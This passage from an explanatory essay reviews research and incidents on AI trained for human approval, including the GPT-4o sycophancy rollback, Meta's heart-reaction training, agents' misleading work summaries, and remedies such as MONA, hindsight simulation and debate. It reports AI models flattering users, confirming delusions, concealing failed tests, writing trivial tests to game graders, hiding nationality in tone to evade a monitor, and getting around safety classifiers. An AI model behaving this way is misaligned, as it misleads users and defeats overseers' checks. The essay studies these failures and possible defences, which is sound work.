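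The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, so the results may understate or overstate manipulation by larger models. Smaller models may be worse at working out what a user wants to hear, but they may also lose their safety training more easily. Williams and colleagues expect stronger optimisation to make manipulation more effective. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more, but they compared only two sizes, and their gold model could not be manipulated in the way a person can.

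The experiments also provide little evidence about slow influence. Carroll and colleagues had proved that, under certain conditions, a system with a long enough horizon will always change the person it serves. Williams and colleagues looked for this effect by training over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond the level seen with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective. Their main results therefore come from training that counted the score after the chatbot had replied only once or twice.

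## Evidence from deployed systems

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on thumbs-ups from simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on thumbs-ups from real users, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update

The update was to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made such updates. After fine-tuning the model on example responses, the company used reinforcement learning with several rewards. These covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The model's behaviour depended on how much weight each reward had.

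The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. They included fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and, to make better use of feedback, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on launches specifically tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each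 new model, did not report sycophancy, but some were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the figures were good and users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers, because it measured much the same reaction as the new training reward. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by agreeing with people would do well on both, so a good A/B result could not rule out that problem.

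The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

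The correction was quick, but effusive flattery is easy to notice. If the update had won approval by leaving out facts that users couldn't check, it could have passed the same tests without giving anyone a reason to complain.

### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI knew directly what it had changed in training, what its tests had found and why it had launched the model, but it was less sure which change had made the model sycophantic. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI simply blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison called that account "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the longer one, which reminded him of the postmortems engineers write after an outage.

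In its longer, more cautious account, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that the changes may together have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

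This account contains two explanations. Thumbs-up data may have rewarded agreement directly, as we would expect from the experiments with simulated users. Or the new signals may simply have weakened the main reward's influence, in which case adding a reward unrelated to approval might have caused similar trouble. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs-up reward, keep everything else the same, and compare the two models. It reported no such comparison. The rollback doesn't distinguish them either, because it reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI also didn't publish how much more sycophantic the new model was, or how much the A/B testers had preferred it.

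Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates, and promised to publish known limitations with each update. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Waiting longer to measure satisfaction gives people time to discover that advice was bad, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and Carroll and colleagues had shown that a longer horizon can reward slower kinds of influence. OpenAI did not say whether it would stop using the thumbs-up reward.

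### Love Reactions at Meta

Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained identically except for the weight given to one user reaction, a heart that Meta calls a Love Reaction. Users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, can add the heart by holding down a finger on a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets one.

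The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would stay. If the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is only a correlation. People who already like a chatbot may both click hearts and come back.

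Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. The reward model therefore predicted approval very well, but it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals. The researchers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

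During training, they combined it with two reward models based on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
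| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The uncertainty is also large, with 95% confidence intervals of 19 to 37% for the aggressive version and less than 1% to 19% for the moderate one.

Han and colleagues describe the drop in the aggressive version's helpfulness as 16%, but a percentage means little on a scale without a natural zero. Under the usual preference formula, a difference of 0.25 between two replies means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but it doesn't fit the claim in the paper's introduction that the method produced up to 28% more Love Reactions "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", because the version with 28% more Love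 Reactions also lost the most helpfulness.

Training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful and led it to use more exclamation marks, but hardly changed the length of its replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one conversation, the aggressive version replied to several gibberish messages, and then to an "ok", by wishing the user well and saying goodbye each time.

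The researchers treat these goodbyes as their main example of reward hacking, but the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Compared with the baseline, about 2% more of the aggressive version's replies contained "bye". If each of those had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would have raised the heart rate by only about 2%, out of a total increase of 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone. Saying goodbye to someone who has just arrived is clearly a fault, but a warmer tone may help a lonely user and do nothing for someone who needs a correct answer, and heart counts don't distinguish between these cases.

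Meta assigned the users at random, which is good evidence that the training caused the increase in hearts. The live test did not measure whether users of the aggressive version received more false answers or made worse decisions. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was a practical way to limit the hacking. They thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance, although its replies contained "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline's.

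### Ratings of harmful conversations

Meta's researchers measured approval but not how the people who gave it were affected. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Mrinank Sharma and one of his three co-authors worked at Anthropic, and Sharma had also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.

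The study defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mostly measures the potential for each kind of harm. For example, the potential for distorted beliefs about reality is severe when a chatbot confirms a delusion. The potential for distorted values or actions is severe when someone systematically lets the chatbot settle moral questions or make many of their personal decisions.

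The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers studied machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

More than 95% of the ratings were reported to be within one level of the human labels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of the human label unless that label was "severe".

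Severe potential for a distorted view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of harm was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, the most common topic.

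In fewer conversations, the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. Users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in this sample) and acted against their values in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret taking advice seldom return to tell the chatbot. But errors by the rating model could also have inflated them, since a false alarm in one of every 2,000 conversations would be enough to produce the larger figure.

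The chatbot distorted reality more often by agreeing with what the user already believed than by inventing things, which was rare. In one group of conversations, people who suspected they were under surveillance presented technical glitches and coincidences as evidence. The chatbot emphatically confirmed their suspicions, and they built larger theories on its answers. Cheng and colleagues produced the same pattern with imagined quarrels, but the beliefs in these conversations can lead someone to lose a job or a marriage.

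To find out how users rated such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

When the transcript showed harm had followed, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, but those who had acted or made judgments against their own values gave far fewer. Some of this second group had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

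The low ratings are partly due to expressions of regret being among the signs the study used to identify these cases. The high ratings after users adopted a false belief are more informative. Someone who now believes the theory has no reason to withdraw the thumbs-up. Carroll and colleagues' imaginary Bob behaved the same way after his conversion. For this kind of harm, delaying the rating would help only if something else showed the user that the belief was wrong.

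The study had no control group. A person in distress may be grateful for any patient reply, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated one that challenged them. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also apply to whole conversations, so it's unclear which reply people liked. Topic alone does not explain the pattern, because the researchers found it in every subject area.

Conversations with potential for harm also became more common in the rated set during 2025, especially from about June. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to the models. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different users may have begun leaving ratings. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people also have fewer reasons to click thumbs-down on technical answers, which would make personal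 conversations a larger share of the rated set.

User approval of these conversations does not mean that training on approval produced them. To examine the training signal itself, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate prompts and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt up to 32 times, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies picked the best answer. Choosing from more answers did not reduce the share of disempowering ones or increase it much. On these artificial prompts, then, selecting answers with the reward model had little effect on behaviour that Claude.ai users rated above average. If Anthropic had rewarded the model for raw thumbs-ups instead, it would probably have encouraged that behaviour.

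### Agents that report on their own work

Outsiders can rarely establish the facts from a transcript about a delusion or a quarrel, but they often can when an agent writes software, because the agent leaves a record of every command it ran and every test that failed. The person who asked for the software usually reads the agent's short summary of that record and decides whether to accept the work. This is Karnofsky's `report` step, except that the agent has already done the work.

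Developers test how candid these summaries are and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In one test from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave the model a prepared record of a coding job and asked it, in general terms, to summarise the work. The record contained problems a user would probably miss, such as failing tests or unbuilt features, and Opus 4.8 failed to disclose them 3.7% of the time. Another test checked whether the model would notice that figures rested on questionable logic and report them anyway. Opus 4.8 never did, and Anthropic describes it as the first model with a perfect score.

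The 3.7% applies to records that Anthropic had filled with hidden failures. If one real job in ten had such a failure, and the model behaved as it did in the test, about one summary in 270 would conceal something. That is a low rate for a single user, but an agent that completes a thousand jobs a day for a company would write nearly four such summaries in that time. The test also covers only failures visible in the record, so it misses cases where an agent never ran the right check and candidly summarises work that doesn't function.

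Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, finds that honesty improved in general and most of all in agentic work. In *GPT 5.5*, on a model from OpenAI, he reports tests on traffic resembling ordinary use. The model presented partial answers as complete less often and made up fewer results from its tools, but it gave more overconfident answers. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. But Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer that it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often.

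So these models seem to have become more honest about what they did, but not about how sure they are. This may be because false claims about actions are easier to catch. A developer can compare "all tests pass" with the log and penalise the claim during training. To penalise false confidence, the developer has to know how confident the model was, and logs don't record that.

Misleading summaries do the most damage when people don't check them. Wu and colleagues found in a survey that even developers who review an agent's code carefully often approve some of its actions without a close look. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern outside programming, where users who asked Claude.ai for messages to send to partners or employers often accepted the text unchanged, with replies such as "perfect" or "I'll send this". The transcripts can't show how carefully these users read the text first,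 and some of the messages may have been exactly what they wanted. Neither study measured how many false reports people accepted. Wen and colleagues could measure this in the laboratory because they knew the right answers.

### Human approval or an automatic grader

Developers no longer train AI only on human reactions. They also use automatic graders, such as programs that run tests or other models that score an answer, and an agent can learn to satisfy a grader without any person having approved of its work. An agent's false report may therefore have a different cause from ChatGPT's flattery, which people rewarded because they liked it.

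Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, provides some evidence of this. According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's alignment assessment, the model occasionally reasoned about how a grader would score its work, and in some of these cases it attempted obfuscation. Researchers found this by examining the model's internal activity, since none of it appeared in the written reasoning. The same assessment reports that the model made far fewer misleading claims about its own actions, so reasoning about the grader did not simply coincide with more false reports. Anthropic discovered the worst behaviour only when it monitored the model in internal use.

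A model's reasoning about a grader suggests that training with graders played a part, but it doesn't prove which reward was responsible. The cause of overconfident answers is even less clear. Human judges could have encouraged them, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study gave cautious answers the lowest ratings. An automatic grader could also have encouraged them if it gave one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that scoring, a model gains by always guessing, and sounding sure doesn't lower its score.

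Some dishonesty may come from training meant to make a model safer. Opus 4.8 was worse than its predecessor at resisting prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably caused this by removing some training on such attacks to avoid making the model dishonest. If he is right, the dishonesty Anthropic was trying to avoid had nothing to do with pleasing users.

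Meta's chatbot is the only deployed system for which a controlled test links changes in replies to training on user approval. Those changes were in tone and unnecessary goodbyes, not in false reports. OpenAI suspected such a link for GPT-4o. For agents that misreport their work, the published evidence does not separate the effects of human approval from those of automatic grading. The person reading the agent's summary is misled either way, but the developer's fix depends on the cause, because more attentive annotators would do little about a model that has learned to satisfy a flawed test program.

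### Outside checks

Companies decide which of these results to publish. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) announced that its newest model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which places a model in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had extended its testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Impossible tasks are especially relevant because the only honest report a model can give is that it failed. But the overall audit score does not show how often a model's reports are false, and Anthropic acknowledged that its testing still had limits.

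Anthropic also had outsiders test Opus 5.5 before its release. One of them, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, spent ten business days testing the model on five tasks. METR studied whether Opus 5.5 had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, and the *System Card* (2026) cites external testing in support of the conclusion that the model had not. METR did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, so its evaluation provides no independent check on the behavioural audit.

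METR (2026) also disclosed that it wrote the first draft of its public summary, that Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and that METR approved the final text. METR received no payment under the agreement, and nothing suggests that Anthropic softened the findings. But readers see only the final version, so they can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

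## Tests of remedies

Outside evaluators can examine a finished model, but developers can also change how it is trained. When a system produces a misleading output, a judge sees part of what the system did and reacts, and training strengthens the behaviour that came before a favourable reaction. Williams and colleagues left this process unchanged and added safety data and filters, but neither reliably stopped their chatbot from manipulating users. Other researchers have changed the process by restricting which behaviour a reaction can strengthen, delaying the reaction, showing the judge more, or replacing the judge with a test.

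### Approving steps instead of results

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed an agent, Arthur, that acts on the approval of an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour, as opposed to the goal-directed behaviour of an agent that picks whatever leads to the best result.

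This makes approval the target, which is what Armstrong had warned against. But Hugh rates actions rather than finished results, which limits what Arthur can gain. A goal-directed chess program plays the move that wins, while Arthur plays the move Hugh thinks is good, even if it knows a better one. Its play is therefore only as good as that of the weaker player, whether that is Arthur or Hugh. The benefit is that Arthur has no reason to start a long scheme that Hugh wouldn't understand, since the first step would not get a high rating. Christiano also expected errors to be milder. If Hugh is too apathetic to rate carefully, Arthur does mediocre work but doesn't work against him.

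Hugh still has to rate actions sensibly. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse if Arthur drives across, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh always gave the detour 0.995, because it is only a minor inconvenience, Arthur would take the detour.

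A critic asked what would stop Arthur from choosing an action that changes Hugh, such as showing him an argument that wins him over completely. Christiano answered that Arthur compares actions using the same version of Hugh. Suppose Hugh always rates action X 0.1 below action Y, but taking X would raise all his ratings by 0.2. He might rate Y 0.6 and X 0.5 at first, then 0.8 and 0.7 after X. A system that maximises the rating it actually receives would choose X, because it would receive 0.7 for X and only 0.6 for Y. Arthur would choose Y, because Hugh prefers Y both before and after the change.

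But if the changed Hugh preferred X, Arthur's choice would depend on whether it expected the original or the changed Hugh to do the rating. Carroll and colleagues later found the same ambiguity in the two versions of Bob. Christiano relied more on keeping each action too small to change Hugh much and having Hugh rate it as if it had not happened.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and with the rewards that follow, while MONA credits it only with what it earns at once:

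$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}$$

The discount $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. In MONA, $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward for step $i$, and $r_i^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The system can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

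In the bridge example, the planner might first choose where to drill for soil samples and later write the report. If it drills only where the ground is firm, the report will contain no bad news and the council will like it. Ordinary training would then reinforce both the choice of sites and the report. Under MONA, the council's reaction does not affect the reward for the choice of sites. An engineer rates the sites on whether they make a sensible survey, which removes the incentive to drill only in firm ground, even if the engineer has never thought of that scheme.

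Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, including sets that all expected the same output, so that a poor program could pass. This model received high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA received lower rewards but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at these problems that training could hardly have improved it. The experiment therefore shows how the cheating develops, but not how common it is in ordinary coding.

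In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model hardly ever mentioned nationality but conveyed it through tone. It credited a Welsh teacher with "a very low debt-to-income ratio", and described an English teacher with identical finances as having very little disposable income. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and switching the nationality did not affect its decisions.

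The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. After ordinary training, the model still used tone instead. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, so the monitor's penalty probably didn't teach it to conceal.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole for a double reward, but it did not do this with a horizon of one step. Less accurate approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task, though even with very noisy approval, some slightly longer horizon let the agent complete the task without blocking the camera.

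The researchers accept that MONA loses some performance. They mention Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but was brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would probably not have taught it. The method is meant for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. The researchers don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes they expect developers to be able to detect and correct.

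The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In one variant of the loan task, the researchers passed each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used its decision as the approval. The model went back to encoding nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible, without using the step's outcome. This runs against the usual advice to judge by results, and it leaves the system with a strong incentive to make the step look sensible.

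MONA therefore does nothing about manipulation that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but they point out that the system can still gain by making a rater think an action will turn out well. A flattering reply takes one step, as does writing a program that recognises the expected tests and returns the memorised answers. The chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-ups learned to encourage gambling even when training counted only one or two replies, so a shorter horizon would have changed little. Developers can divide the work into steps small enough to judge, but a system can still leave the gravel out of a one-page summary in a single step.

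### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

A judge who has seen how the advice turned out is harder to mislead with a single reply. But real consequences can take years to appear and may hurt people, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate them in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A language model simulates what the user would do after talking to the chatbot and what would result, and the judge sees this before giving a rating.

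Their main test was set in an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot has a table of features that the customer can't see. The researchers defined the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, it is the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $400 when the cheapest costs $300 gets 0.75.

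Researchers trained small Llama models as shopping chatbots, using the preferences of a customer simulated by a larger Llama model. When the customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions without 8K resolution had it. When the customer instead gave ratings after the simulated purchase, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot admitted when no product was suitable.

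The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
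|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Yet the two chatbots got almost the same immediate ratings, so a company comparing customer satisfaction in an A/B test would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but they found no significant correlation for the first chatbot.

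The differences are large, but the task suits the method. Participants shopped to meet requirements the researchers had assigned, chose from a few fixed questions and read replies written in advance. The table of features covered everything that mattered, and buyers found out immediately whether the product met their requirements. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so their second rating could not penalise a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

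The method also needs a simulation that the chatbot can't influence. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation may contain errors, and may even come from the chatbot's own model of the world, as long as the errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A simulator that is wrong about some televisions will be wrong whatever the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. But if the simulator is given the conversation and treats the chatbot's claims as true, it will show the customer enjoying an 8K picture that the television can't produce, and training will reward the lie again. The researchers therefore suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's instructions.

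Independent errors can still produce bad advice. If the simulator doesn't account for floods washing gravel away, it will show the council a bridge that stands for a century, and the councillors will approve the plan again. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences which unfold over many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight for a different reason. Once ratings depend on consequences, a system can raise its ratings by arranging those consequences over several steps, as their model did when approval came from the frozen decision-maker. They would keep approval based on foresight and use other methods against one-step deception. Their objection matters most for capable agents that act over long periods. The false claim about the television is the more immediate problem for a shopping chatbot that answers two questions.

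Judging in hindsight also fails if the consequences don't correct the judge's false belief. This may have happened with the Claude.ai users who adopted a false belief and then gave a thumbs-up.

### Debate

Developers can avoid waiting for the outcome by giving the judge a second system that has an incentive to point out what the first one left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents against each other in a zero-sum game. The agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. If the planner's summary leaves out the gravel, its opponent can win by citing the page of the soil survey that mentions it.

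The proposal has a mathematical motivation. A judge with limited time who works alone can check an answer only if it comes with a short proof. Problems whose answers can be checked this way form a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class. It covers whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the Computation takes an astronomical amount of time. In a debate about a chess move, for example, the opponent names the reply that it thinks refutes the move, the first player answers, and the judge follows that one line to its end instead of the whole tree of continuations that worried Yudkowsky.

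The original debate framework assumes perfect debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that it could require the honest side to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do. The paper's protocols let the honest side win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. This removes one obstacle in theory, but it doesn't establish that human judges will recognise the winning argument.

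In the 2018 paper's experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. Later tests with people had mixed results. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an early study in which debate did not help readers who were short of time, and another in which it worked better than a single adviser.

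*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test with QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. In a debate, two language models with access to the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison condition, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. A tool marked quotations that appeared in the story, and the judges knew to trust only those.

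Judges who saw only the question and the answers were right 60% of the time. With one adviser they were right 78% of the time, and with a debate 88%, so adding an opponent cut the error rate from 22% to 12%. The test phase included 953 judgments by trained annotators. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy. Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. In debates where they could not ask questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments and right in 94% of those, which implies about 77% accuracy for the rest.

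This comparison is harsh on lone advisers, because those in the experiment were wrong half the time and most real advisers do better. Its second part bears more directly on approval as a target. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model of the judge rated most convincing. Judges became less accurate when lone advisers were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill than its opponent did.

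The same kind of selection for approval therefore had opposite effects depending on whether somebody argued back. This trend was found with language models as judges and by choosing among samples, which is much weaker optimisation than a full training run. Without the quotation tool, a debater on the wrong side could have invented a story to fit its answer. Khan and colleagues warn that their judges lacked only information, and that verified quotations would help less if a future system could reason better than its judge.

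The gains from debate look smaller when judges start with opinions of their own, as they usually do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy in assessing claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged the debates with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Developers might replace human judges with such models, but models have their own weaknesses as judges.

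In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported that human accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it ($p = 0.028$), though people still got more than two in five questions wrong. The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with $p = 1.0$ that difference is no evidence of a carry-over. When weaker language models were the judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvement to a decline.

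*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat a single adviser in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points once a critic was added. Human reviewers could also check less if they assume the critic has already done it.

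The same study found that further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, and that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with fewer resources. A developer can therefore try a single critique first, after measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what it reads. All of these problems had answers a program could verify, so the finding may not extend to plans.

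A judge can also respond to how a debater argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) isolates this effect by having a model write each speech from a fixed set of facts, evidence and conclusions while the researchers control the style. The paper concludes that cognitive biases are a serious problem for debate. Competition removes the advantage of hiding a fact that the opponent knows, but both debaters can still gain from a style that appeals to the judge.

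Training a system to win debates must also make it honest outside them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to keep a research agent from sabotaging its company's work, for instance by producing false results. The agent must have become good at debating, good debating must imply that it is mostly honest, its honesty must not decline much once deployed, and the work must tolerate some errors. The experiments with judges mainly concern the link between winning and honesty, and so far only for questions with known answers. Buhl lists research problems that still need to be solved before the argument would be convincing.

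### Training for answers that people can check

A second debater is unnecessary if the first answer is clear enough for the judge to find its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to train a large language model to write answers this clear, using school mathematics problems. This model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct.

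Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier first learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions. The prover then writes new solutions in either a helpful role, which rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, which rewards incorrect solutions that convince it. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so it learns to catch the tricks that fooled the last one. This deals with the problem of annotators who keep approving the same mistake, because each round of training searches for the verifier's errors and corrects them.

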